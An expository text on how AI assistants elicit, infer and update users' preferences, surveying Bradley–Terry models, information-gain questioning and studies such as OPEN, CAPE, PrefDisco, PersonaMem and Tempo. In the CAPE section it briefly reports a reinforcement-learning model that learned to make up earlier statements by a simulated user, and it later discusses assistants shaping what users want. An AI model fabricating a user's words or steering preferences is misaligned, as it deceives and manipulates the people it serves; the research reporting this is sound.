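Many elicitation systems interpret a choice between two options with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a chosen over b) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here φ(a) is the list of option a's scores on each feature, and θ is the list of weights the person gives those features. The option's total, θ·φ(a), is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. The larger the gap between the two options' totals, the more predictable the choice. If the totals are equal, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either option.

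In the earlier example of the chief executive, the Socratic dialogue led the short framework by 6.9 to 5.5 with weights of 0.7 for depth and 0.3 for speed, so under the model she would choose the dialogue with probability σ(1.4), or 80%. With the weights swapped, the framework led by 7.5 to 4.1, and she would choose it with probability 97%. If the assistant considers both sets of weights equally likely and she picks the framework, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the speed-first weights from 50% to 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.20), or 83%, without her having to state a weight. The exact figure depends on the scale of the scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, the same gap would be ten times larger and her choice would be almost certain under the model.

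### Choosing the next question

An assistant can compare questions by working out how much each one would reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − average over answers y of H(θ | q, y)

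Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the chief executive's top priority for the flight is cost, a 30% chance that it is time and a 20% chance that it is comfort. It can pick one of these and ask whether it comes first. Suppose also that 10% of answers are wrong because people misread the question or answer carelessly.

If the assistant asks about cost, the chance of a "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. The answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. Noise from the 10% error rate accounts for 0.47 bits of that, which leaves 0.53 bits of information about her. If the assistant asks about comfort, the chance of a "yes" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It can already guess this answer fairly well, so the entropy is only 0.83 bits, and subtracting the noise leaves 0.36 bits.

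| Question | Chance of "yes" | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Does cost come first? | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Does time come first? | 0.34 | 0.46 bits |
| Does comfort come first? | 0.26 | 0.36 bits |

So the assistant asks about cost. A "yes" raises the probability of cost to 0.90 and leaves 0.06 for time and 0.04 for comfort. A "no" lowers the probability of cost to 0.10 and raises that of time to 0.54 and comfort to 0.36.

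The assistant can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. *VISTA* (2026), a method that infers people's values from a few survey answers, stops once the best remaining question would yield less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best first question. Suppose the fraction is 30%. If the user answers "yes" on cost, the best remaining question is about time and would yield 0.14 bits, or 26% of the original 0.53, so the assistant books the flight. If the user answers "no", the question about time would yield 0.53 bits, so the assistant asks it.

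Bits measure uncertainty, though, and some uncertainty doesn't affect the assistant's choice. If the cheapest flight is also the fastest, the assistant will book it whether the user cares more about cost or time. It should then ask about comfort, even though that question scores lowest in the table, because a "yes" would raise comfort to 0.69 and change the booking. An answer about cost would not change it. VISTA avoids part of this problem by measuring what an answer reveals about the later responses it has to predict, rather than about the user in general.

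### Language models as interviewers, 2023–2024

Before language models, someone had to define the features and write the questions for every new subject. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, showed that a model could do both, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). In some groups, GPT-4 spent five minutes questioning each participant about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes/no questions or invented examples for the participant to label. Participants in other groups each wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

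The experiment had 388 participants, 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. GPT-4's questions led to better final predictions than participants' written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and yes/no questions did so in all three tasks. The groups were too small to establish an advantage on the moral questions. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

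*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) calculates which question to ask instead of relying on GPT-4's intuition. In each of 150 shopping tasks, a simulated user wanted one of ten similar products. GPT-4 proposed eight yes/no questions and judged which answers would fit which products, and an algorithm picked the question with the highest expected information gain. A question that splits ten equally likely products five and five yields one bit, while one that singles out one product yields 0.47. This method identified the right product more often after three questions than ordinary prompting did after four. By the fourth question there was little information left to gain, as one would expect, since ten equally likely products amount to only 3.3 bits of uncertainty.

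A user who wants exactly one product and has no feelings about the other nine is a crude model of a person. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, replaced it with Bradley–Terry weights. Their system, OPEN, works in these steps:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether a news article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
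2. The system draws many possible sets of weights, with more variation for the features GPT-4 ranked highly.
3. It finds the pair of options, each with two features, whose comparison has the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a readable question with an invented article for each option.
5. After the answer, the sets of weights that made it likely gain influence, and the system draws new sets around them.

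About 40 people used each version for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. OPEN predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers, which suggests that an explicit record of weights helps even when a language model is given the whole conversation. OPEN's comparisons were also more informative than those GPT-4 generated. GPT-4's open questions worked much better than its comparisons, but not as well as the full system. One participant complained that the chatbot asking open questions seemed to have "its own 'agenda'".

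### Starting with an unknown user

OPEN learns about each person from scratch, apart from GPT-4's ranking. Bose and colleagues' system, CAPE, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. A new user's answer about one preference then changes CAPE's estimates of all the others, including ones it never asks about.

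In one test, the task is to explain why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks how much the user wants a conversational tone. One user strongly wants it, so CAPE asks next about humour. Another strongly dislikes it, so CAPE asks about formal definitions. In five questions, it finds all three things each user cares about.

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE, which has only about 12,000 parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the language model held whole conversations and received a score at the end of each. Such a score doesn't show which question was useful, and the model ended up asking nearly everyone the same things. On the walking task, it found one of the first user's three preferences and none of the second's.

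The table gives results for four kinds of reasoning task. A score of 0 means the reply suits the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it suits the user as well as a reply written with the full profile.

| Method | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
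| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise the gap between CAPE, which averages 80.8, and reinforcement learning, which averages 68.5. The third row matters more for anyone designing an assistant. Giving every user what the average user wants, without asking anything, scores 75.5, so CAPE's five questions add about five points. Little of that gain comes from choosing the questions carefully. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the remaining gap and five random ones closed 21%, a difference equivalent to asking each user about one more question. On the social and common-sense tasks, the population average beats reinforcement learning with no questions at all. This makes it less impressive that, as Bose and colleagues report, reinforcement learning needs more than 15 times as many questions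 as CAPE to do equally well on those tasks.

The results therefore depended mostly on knowledge of other people, who were simulated. Language models wrote their profiles and may have produced tidier combinations of preferences than real people have. The simulated users also answered consistently and briefly. When Bose and colleagues tried more talkative ones, the reinforcement-learning model learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

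A developer without a collection of profiles could ask a language model for the starting guess. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) tried this and found that the model was badly overconfident. The plausible range it gave for each weight had to be made about 16 times wider before a few observed choices could shift the estimates.

### What happens when models ask unaided

Commercial assistants have mostly relied on the model to decide what to ask. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that CAPE's tests come from, measured how well this works. It paired problems from ten existing tests, in subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, with simulated users who had hidden preferences about the explanation, producing 10,000 cases. Each of 21 models answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the user's full profile.

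In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), replies suited users worse after the model questioned them than with no attempt to personalise. Bose and colleagues describe this as 29% of attempts, but each combination's result is an average over many conversations. In nine of the 61, the drop was two points or less, so chance could account for it. Even the best combination achieved only 40% of the improvement that the full profile made possible.

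On average, models asked about one and a half of the five questions they were allowed. Those that asked more tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445). But when models had to ask a fixed number of two, four or eight questions, their replies to social problems improved as the number rose, while those to mathematical and scientific problems got worse. Li, Bose and colleagues suspect that models change parts of a reply that were already fine.

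Personalisation also made models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems without it, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking about preferences. Most of the loss therefore comes from trying to follow preferences rather than from asking about them. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and current ones may well have narrowed both gaps.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the questions assistants ask. Each simulated user had one to three unstated preferences and answered only what the assistant asked, for up to ten questions. One user wanted restaurant recommendations for Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini began with broad questions and asked about dietary restrictions in its third. A small Qwen model asked about Indian food, then regions of India, dishes from one region,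 and festivals, before asking about dietary restrictions in its fifth question.

With three hidden preferences, all four models satisfied about 90% of users on medical questions but only 20% to 50% on shopping. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the assistant wrote a full reply after every question and a judge model ended the conversation as soon as a reply satisfied all the preferences. A real assistant doesn't get that signal. The models were also small and are now old.

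The most common errors came after the user had answered, so better questions wouldn't fix them. The assistant learned a preference and then contradicted it later in the conversation, or only partly applied it in its reply.

Showing users a draft might be a better use of their time. In a version of the test where simulated users could comment on a draft summary instead of answering the question, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 64–80% to 98–100%. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider this unrealistic because real users rarely stay so engaged, but people often correct a draft without being prompted. It is less realistic that the simulated users had a complete list of their own preferences to check the draft against.

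### What questions cost the user

A question that improves a reply only slightly may not be worth asking. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants saw a direct answer alongside two kinds of follow-up question and often preferred the direct answer. They were most open to questions when the user wanted advice on a dilemma or help with something creative.

Some people mind being asked about their preferences much less than others do. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes an assistant that asks for preferences through controls it generates on the screen, and reactions to it varied more between users than between tasks. An assistant's user model could therefore include how much questioning the user tolerates. That would also help the assistant decide whether to ask again about something it has already recorded.

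Users may not know what matters to them. After the OPEN study, Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance and converted the rankings into weights. These weights predicted the same people's choices of articles poorly, and worse than the weights OPEN had learned from their comparisons. The format may be part of the problem, since a ranking by importance doesn't show whether a reader seeks out politics or avoids it. But people also misdescribe simple rules. A participant in the GATE study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and then accepted one ending in ".edu".

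### Preferences that form during the question

The person with the email rule may have described a settled preference badly, or may not have had one. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) argued that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then put one together from whatever the question makes them think of. He illustrates this with an old joke in which a baseball umpire says pitches are nothing until he calls them.

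His main evidence comes from gambles, including an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Players considered two bets, a safer one and one with a bigger prize, each worth nine chips on average. They chose each about equally often, but they usually set a higher minimum selling price on the one with the bigger prize. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other.

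Economists tried to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes, letting people say they were indifferent and having economists run the sessions, in case people behaved differently around psychologists. The reversals persisted through these changes and disappeared only in experimental markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

Slovic favours the explanation that a question draws attention to whatever matches the form of the answer, so someone who has to name a price thinks about the prize money. In one study, replacing cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one. In *Preference reversals and the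 measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues found similar reversals when people compared cleaner air with consumer goods.

This means an assistant can draw opposite conclusions about what a user cares about from two reasonable questions. The chief executive will probably think about money if the assistant asks for the most she would pay to avoid a stopover, but she may think about the airport if it shows her two flights. Neither answer is obviously her real preference.

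### When an unstable answer is still useful

Some answers reflect preferences people already hold, and repeating a question can show how firm those preferences are. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies had 82 participants. In cases where nearly everyone agreed, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. In controversial cases this fell to between 86% and 88%, and people changed their answers more often when they found the decision difficult.

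Asking a person once about a controversial case will therefore get their less usual answer roughly one time in seven. For someone who is inconsistent at that rate, taking the majority of three answers would reduce this to about 5%, if the answers are independent. Few users would put up with being asked everything three times, but an assistant could ask three times about a decision that matters, or compare answers that come up naturally over several weeks.

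*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports much more inconsistency in the ratings that developers use to train language models. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. For 17% of the pairs of requests that differed only in wording, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart.

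They conclude that developers should sort users' answers before learning from them. Someone who rates a greeting at 10 and then at 100 probably has no preference about it, and the assistant should discard both ratings. But someone who rates a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity at 87 and later at 54 may care both that the answer is balanced and that it is evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model can reasonably learn a weak preference from a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, as long as the variation doesn't come from wording or order.

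They suggest testing for this by repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options and comparing answers to related questions. None of these tests would catch a consistent misunderstanding. If the chief executive always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", her answers will be stable, but an assistant that takes it to mean "informative" will misinterpret them every time.

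Preferences can also become more stable with practice. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and rely on existing ones once they have experience. Their first experiment tested 84 students with unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment, because people have no existing preferences about those. Some students only read descriptions or listened to sounds one at a time. Others made easy choices, in which one option was plainly better, or hard ones that involved trade-offs. Preferences stabilised fastest among the students who made hard choices. This supports asking users to compare options that involve trade-offs. For example, choosing between a cheap flight with a stopover and an expensive direct one may help an undecided traveller work out what she wants.

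The same effect gives the assistant influence over her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if interaction shapes preferences, user satisfaction doesn't prove that an assistant is good, because the assistant may have taught users to want what it offers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked for this in the GATE study by comparing the later judgements of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They saw no difference, but they compared the share of each group that answered "yes", so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Five minutes of questioning is also short compared with months of daily use.

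An assistant can at least record how it asked. The note "Prefers cheaper flights" leaves out how the question was asked, which Slovic warned can shape the answer. "Chose the cheaper flight in three of four comparisons, on business trips, with the order of options varied" takes one more line in the evidence field and shows that the preference is real but weak enough to check before booking a twelve-hour journey with two stopovers.

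## Inferring priorities from conversation and behaviour

An assistant can also learn from what a user says and does anyway, which costs her no effort. But she didn't produce this evidence to answer a question about her preferences, so most of it has more than one explanation. In one week, the chief executive's assistant might pick up these signals:

| Signal | Example | What it may show | Another explanation |
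|---|---|---|---|
| Passing remark | "Fix this email, I have to leave for my daughter's match" | Family comes before work | It was her turn to drive |
| Correction | "Shorter, please" | She prefers short replies | She was reading on her phone |
| Edit to a draft | Deletes a paragraph about the budget | She dislikes detail | The figures changed that morning |
| Choice between options | Books the cheaper flight | Cost matters more than comfort | Company policy requires it |
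| Computer activity | Spends six hours on a spreadsheet | The project matters to her | A colleague is ill |

### Three stages and their errors

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides the assistant's work into three stages. A model first extracts attributes, which are statements about the user such as "is a Java developer" or "prefers bullet points". It then selects the attributes relevant to the current request and uses them in the reply. Zhang and colleagues took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and paid people to judge the output of each stage.

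At the first stage, the annotators rejected or doubted an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real rather than simulated. In 54% of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by inferring from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16%, it had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user. One user asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded the applicant's five years of marketing experience as the user's own.

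At the second stage, each annotator considered about 20% of the attributes relevant to a given request, while the five models selected 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, so a vote among several models wouldn't solve the problem. Training a small Qwen model on human judgements helped more, raising the share of its selected attributes that people also considered relevant from 27% to 61%. Before training, the model had treated "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question.

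In the third stage, the models received only attributes that most annotators had judged relevant, but the annotators still rated 54.6% of the personalised replies as equal to or worse than a generic one. The annotators were strangers judging on the user's behalf, so the users themselves might have rated the replies higher. But an assistant that had to select the attributes itself would probably have done worse.

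Zhang and colleagues define an attribute as stable and independent of context, which rules out priorities such as "this quarter, speed matters more than depth".

### Preferences that users reveal in passing

Most people use chatbots to get tasks done and reveal their preferences only incidentally. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether chatbots can pick up on such preferences. GPT-5 wrote its conversations for 1,000 invented users with more than 20,000 preferences between them. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions what she eats. A later question offers four reasonable replies, only one of which suits her.

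GPT-5-Chat chose the right reply 45.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,000 similar questions about other users. Its accuracy was 53.8% with the full history and 55.2% with a short written memory instead. Part of its lead may come from familiarity with the benchmark, because it was trained on questions from the same generator and GPT-5-Chat was not. The larger Qwen model in the HabitusMem tests later did slightly better with the full history and without this training.

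The OpenAI models that Jiang and colleagues tested averaged 48.9% accuracy when a preference fitted a stereotype of the user's background and 33.0% when it went against one. The models seem to have filled gaps in the evidence with generalisations about similar people. This makes them least accurate for unusual users, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, measured how much it matters how openly a user expresses a preference. Their benchmark is RealPref, which Jain and colleagues also used to test STARK. Its invented users express 1,000 of their 1,300 preferences in conversation, each in four versions. For someone who likes quiet restaurants, the versions might be:

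1. a direct statement, such as "I don't like noisy restaurants"
2. the same statement in the middle of a longer conversation about a birthday
3. a hint that avoids words like "prefer", such as "Who goes out to dinner to shout?"
4. experiences spread over several sessions, such as looking forward to a popular bar and later mentioning that she left after twenty minutes

The models' open-ended replies followed users' preferences less well as users expressed them less directly, and as unrelated conversations lengthened the history from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. At the same total length, scores fell further when more of the unrelated text came between the clue to the preference and the question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini declined most. The other five models had less room to decline because they rarely followed preferences even when users stated them plainly.

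At 142,000 tokens, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped the two GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval or worked examples did. The models could evidently find many of the preferences but didn't do so without a reminder. Models did worse on the remaining 300 preferences, which never appear in the conversations and have to be inferred from the others. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products.

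In PersonaMem-v2, by contrast, accuracy hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Its filler is coding and mathematics problems, which are probably easier to ignore than RealPref's small talk and everyday questions.

### Learning from the user's next message

A user's next message is evidence about the reply she has just read. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, describe a system called VARS that learns from this weak feedback. Words such as "thanks" produce a positive reward and words such as "redo" a negative one, and VARS reduces the reward if the user has changed the subject. Meanwhile, a small model extracts preferences from the conversation as notes, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". For a new request, VARS ranks the notes by this formula:

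score = relevance to the request + z · v

Here v and z are lists of numbers that represent the note and the user, respectively. When the reward is better than usual, z moves towards the notes the assistant has just used, and when it is worse, z moves away from them. One part of z carries over between sessions, and another resets to zero each session.

Hao and colleagues tested VARS on mathematics and coding with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions. It completed 55.2% of the tasks, compared with 54.4% for an assistant that wrote a summary after each session and 54.3% for one with no memory. The difference between VARS and the summary-writing assistant could easily be due to chance. VARS did save the users some effort, as they wrote about 7% less than with the summaries, and 26.4% of sessions ran out of turns, compared with 28.8%.

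It is less clear that z captures what individual users want. Users with similar preferences ended up with only slightly more similar values of z (a correlation of 0.04). The reward is also crude, since a user may write "thanks" when she has given up, and "redo" doesn't show which preference the reply violated. The small model finds 97.5% of the preferences in a conversation, but only 37.7% of its notes are correct, so VARS depends heavily on the ranking to keep the incorrect notes out of the reply.

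### Edits to the assistant's drafts

An edit shows exactly what the user changed but not why. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that plans outreach and drafts emails. After each edit, a language model writes a sentence about the change and the circumstances, for example that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first asking Jack about dates. The assistant learns from changes to an email's format and style but ignores changes to its content, such as a different date. *Promptile* (2026), a tool that suggests reusable fragments of a user's old prompts, also learns from whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each fragment. If the user often rejects a fragment in one kind of situation, the tool ranks it lower in similar ones.

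Ignoring changes of content makes sense, because many of them rest on information the assistant never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical encounters in which clinicians corrected AI-drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a clinician might have added a recent test result. In an experiment with partly simulated edits, models trained on all the edits produced more unsupported statements, and filtering out the unsupported edits largely prevented this.

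Jeong and colleagues also filtered out personal edits, such as turning prose into bullet points, because they wanted a model that would suit clinicians in general. An assistant for one clinician should learn mainly from such edits.

Learning someone's style from their edits is hard. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) analysed edits by 30 people who adapted ten summaries for children or busy managers. For some participants, GPT-4o received their last five edits as examples, and for others it kept a running list of inferred preferences. Only the running list produced drafts that needed less editing over time. Just eight people used that version, and all seem to have mostly deleted sentences. In one case, the list correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but later summaries were no shorter because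 the entry didn't include a target length.

A draft also influences the person editing it. Gröner and Chiou note the concern that people may edit a draft only until it is acceptable, leaving a result that may differ from what they would have written themselves. An unedited sentence is therefore weak evidence that the user likes it.

### Activity on the user's computer

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that infers statements about a person from emails or screenshots. A language model proposes each statement with a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. As new evidence arrives, the system retrieves related statements and revises them. In their example, it first infers that a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. When the user sends one to a colleague during a meeting, it infers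 with higher confidence that the recipes are a regular distraction.

Eighteen participants each supplied their 200 most recent emails and judged a sample of the statements the system inferred about them, rating 76% as accurate. In a second study, the system monitored five people's screens for five days, and 79% of the statements were accurate. Some of the statements concerned priorities. For example, one participant confirmed that they put communication with their advisor ahead of communication with other people. Other statements were true of almost anyone, such as that the user knew investments could lose money.

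An assistant also needs to know which of its inferences to trust. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the confidence in a statement, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17 on emails and 0.28 on screens. Shaikh and colleagues call both results well calibrated and say the errors come mostly from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. But a fixed confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18 on the emails, and a fixed 50% would have scored 0.25 on the screens, better than the system. The confidence values were most useful at the top of the scale, where every email statement with the maximum confidence was correct.

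In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) went further by trying to infer people's long-term goals. Their system, Tempo, groups what appears on the screen into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into goals. It linked both Sapkota's interest in classical music and research into health monitoring for family members to a wish to stay connected with home while living abroad.

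Tempo inferred people's goals by observing 14 participants for a week and using their self-descriptions, which were answers to twelve questions, including some about priorities. Participants rated 80% of the inferred goals as accurate, compared with 79% for a version without the self-descriptions. The gap was wider when they judged whether a goal reflected their priorities or only what they happened to do. They rated 87% of the goals positively with the self-descriptions and 73% without them, so that improvement came from asking people rather than watching them. The self-descriptions also caused some errors. For example, one participant had to point out that they were not changing careers to become a software engineer.

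### Why behaviour misleads

Some behaviour has nothing to do with the user's tastes. In Shaikh and colleagues' study, one statement inferred from a participant's email wrongly listed the subject of a phishing message as an interest. Gifts cause a similar problem because they reflect the recipient's tastes more than the buyer's. In the PersonaMem-v2 tests, models were right 42.1% of the time about users' own preferences, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences apart from the user's. The second figure is no better than guessing, though its margin of error is wide (11.7 points either way).

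Time spent on something is also a poor measure of its importance. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) includes a user who keeps switching between a cricket match and charts of a model in training. Even perfectly predicting the next click wouldn't reveal which one the user would rather give up. Sapkota and colleagues found that Tempo's goals overrepresented work, probably because people's work happens on a computer more than their private lives do.

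One response is to require repeated evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million records of social media activity, in which nearly 64% of the actions were skips. People may skip a post because they dislike it, but also because they are busy or scrolling quickly, so a single skip is given no weight. An explicit action, such as a "like", adds one point towards a preference, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, adds half a point. A lasting preference requires 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, the equivalent of 100 implicit actions. A short-term interest requires only three points.

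A choice that a user makes repeatedly is less likely to be an accident, but a constraint could still explain it. Suppose the assistant thinks the chief executive is equally likely to put price or comfort first when she flies. Suppose also that, when free to choose, people who put price first book the cheaper flight 90% of the time, and people who put comfort first do so 20% of the time. One cheap booking would then raise the probability that she puts price first from 50% to 82%.

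Suppose there is also a 50% chance that her company requires the cheapest fare. One cheap booking then raises the probability that she cares about price to only 61%, and after ten in a row it is 57%, because an unbroken run is also evidence of the policy. The assistant would learn more from a single trip that she pays for herself than from all ten.

PersonaMem-v3 partly allows for behaviour that doesn't reflect what a user cares about. Before linking a preference to a deeper motive, a language model has to check whether a trend, a mood, habitual scrolling or the platform's recommendations would explain the behaviour better. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.8 with search tools, scored 53.7% across all tasks. But a language model also wrote the profiles that many of the answers depend on, and no user confirmed them.

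### What evidence and scope labels can fix

Belief records, which have fields for evidence and scope, help most when a claim goes further than its evidence. A record such as "Asked for one French translation on 3 May" is true whether or not the user is learning French. Zhang and colleagues tested a related safeguard, in which a small classifier flagged attributes that the conversation didn't support and the original model revised them. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. Some of this gain may come from vaguer claims, which are easier to accept but less useful.

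A link to the evidence also lets users find out why a claim is wrong. Tempo had interpreted Sapkota's messages about ethics paperwork and a research paper as an effort to become more visible in the profession. Sapkota opened the entry, saw which messages it was based on and removed it. Tempo then moved the messages to a research activity.

A scope label such as "for her brother's birthday" would stop an assistant from treating a gift as evidence of the buyer's own taste. But the assistant can write that label only if the buyer mentions her brother. Otherwise, the most accurate record is that she once asked for bands like Nirvana, for an unknown purpose. Similarly, a record of her flights could list all ten bookings with their dates and fares, and limit the claim to business trips, but still not show that she had no choice.

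## Detecting that a user's priorities have changed

The record of the chief executive's ten cheap flights would also go out of date if her company dropped its fare policy or she began to care more about arriving rested. Her assistant could learn of such a change in three ways, each with a different problem.

| How the change shows | Example | What the assistant has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The user states it | "From now on, book direct flights" | Which of two statements is current |
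| An event implies it | "My back surgery is on Friday" | Whether the event changes the preference, and to what |
| Time has passed | No mention of flights for a year | How likely the old statement is to hold |

### Changes the user states

Small models often miss a change in priorities even when the user states it and the assistant only has to follow the latest statement. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long texts in which one item repeatedly received a new value among unrelated lines, then asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, was almost perfect on texts of the same length in which the value never changed. It got worse as old values accumulated, and in 331 of its 333 errors it gave an old value of the right item.

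Guo and colleagues found that when Qwen answered with a user's old preference, its activations still contained information about the current one. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, on conversations in which users revise their preferences for meals, music or ways of learning. In cases where Qwen made this error, the probe gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8% among 21 candidates. They trace the error to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier part of the text counts towards the next word. Several old preferences can together outweigh the current one even if none does so alone. For example, if the current preference gets twice as much attention as each of four old ones, its share of the total is only a third.

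A model is more likely to answer with a user's old preference when that preference is repeated close to the question. In one dialogue, a user switches from visual learning to reading, and later mentions that visual was an earlier choice that no longer applies. Qwen still answered "visual". It gave old answers 25.5% of the time when the repeated preference was labelled as outdated in this way, and in at least three-quarters of dialogues when it wasn't. Belief records that still show old preferences could therefore mislead a small model. Larger models seem to handle them well. GPT-4o gave no old answers in a similar test, and the agents that read HabitusMem's records got nine in ten such cases right.

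Newer models also handle long runs of simple updates. After 256 old values, GPT-5 answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value 32 times. Newer models still often fail when the updates depend on one another. In warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Few users change their preferences 2,000 times, so this result matters more for agents that manage stock than for ones that track preferences.

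Ordinary histories contain fewer revisions but mix them with a great deal else. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated ten professionals who tell an assistant about their tastes, activities and goals for up to three months. In the resulting benchmark, Memora, more than a third of the entries in the log of what the assistant should know are updates or deletions. The score for each answer includes a penalty for outdated information:

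score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and A is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of facts of both kinds. Suppose a film recommendation should reflect three current tastes and avoid one that the user has dropped, such as a liking for a particular director. A reply that reflects all four has P = 1, A = 0 and λ = 0.25, so it scores 0.75, which is lenient if it recommends a film by that director.

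Six memory systems lost more points to this penalty as the histories grew, from an average of 18 after a week to 30 after three months, on a scale that runs to 300. Uddin and colleagues also read 25 faulty recommendations by the best system for that task and found that 16 relied on an outdated preference. In one, the system recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. On questions that asked the systems to recall or calculate something, most errors came from incomplete retrieval, so outdated preferences mainly harm recommendations. All six systems ran on GPT-4o mini, and current products probably do better.

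### Changes that an event implies

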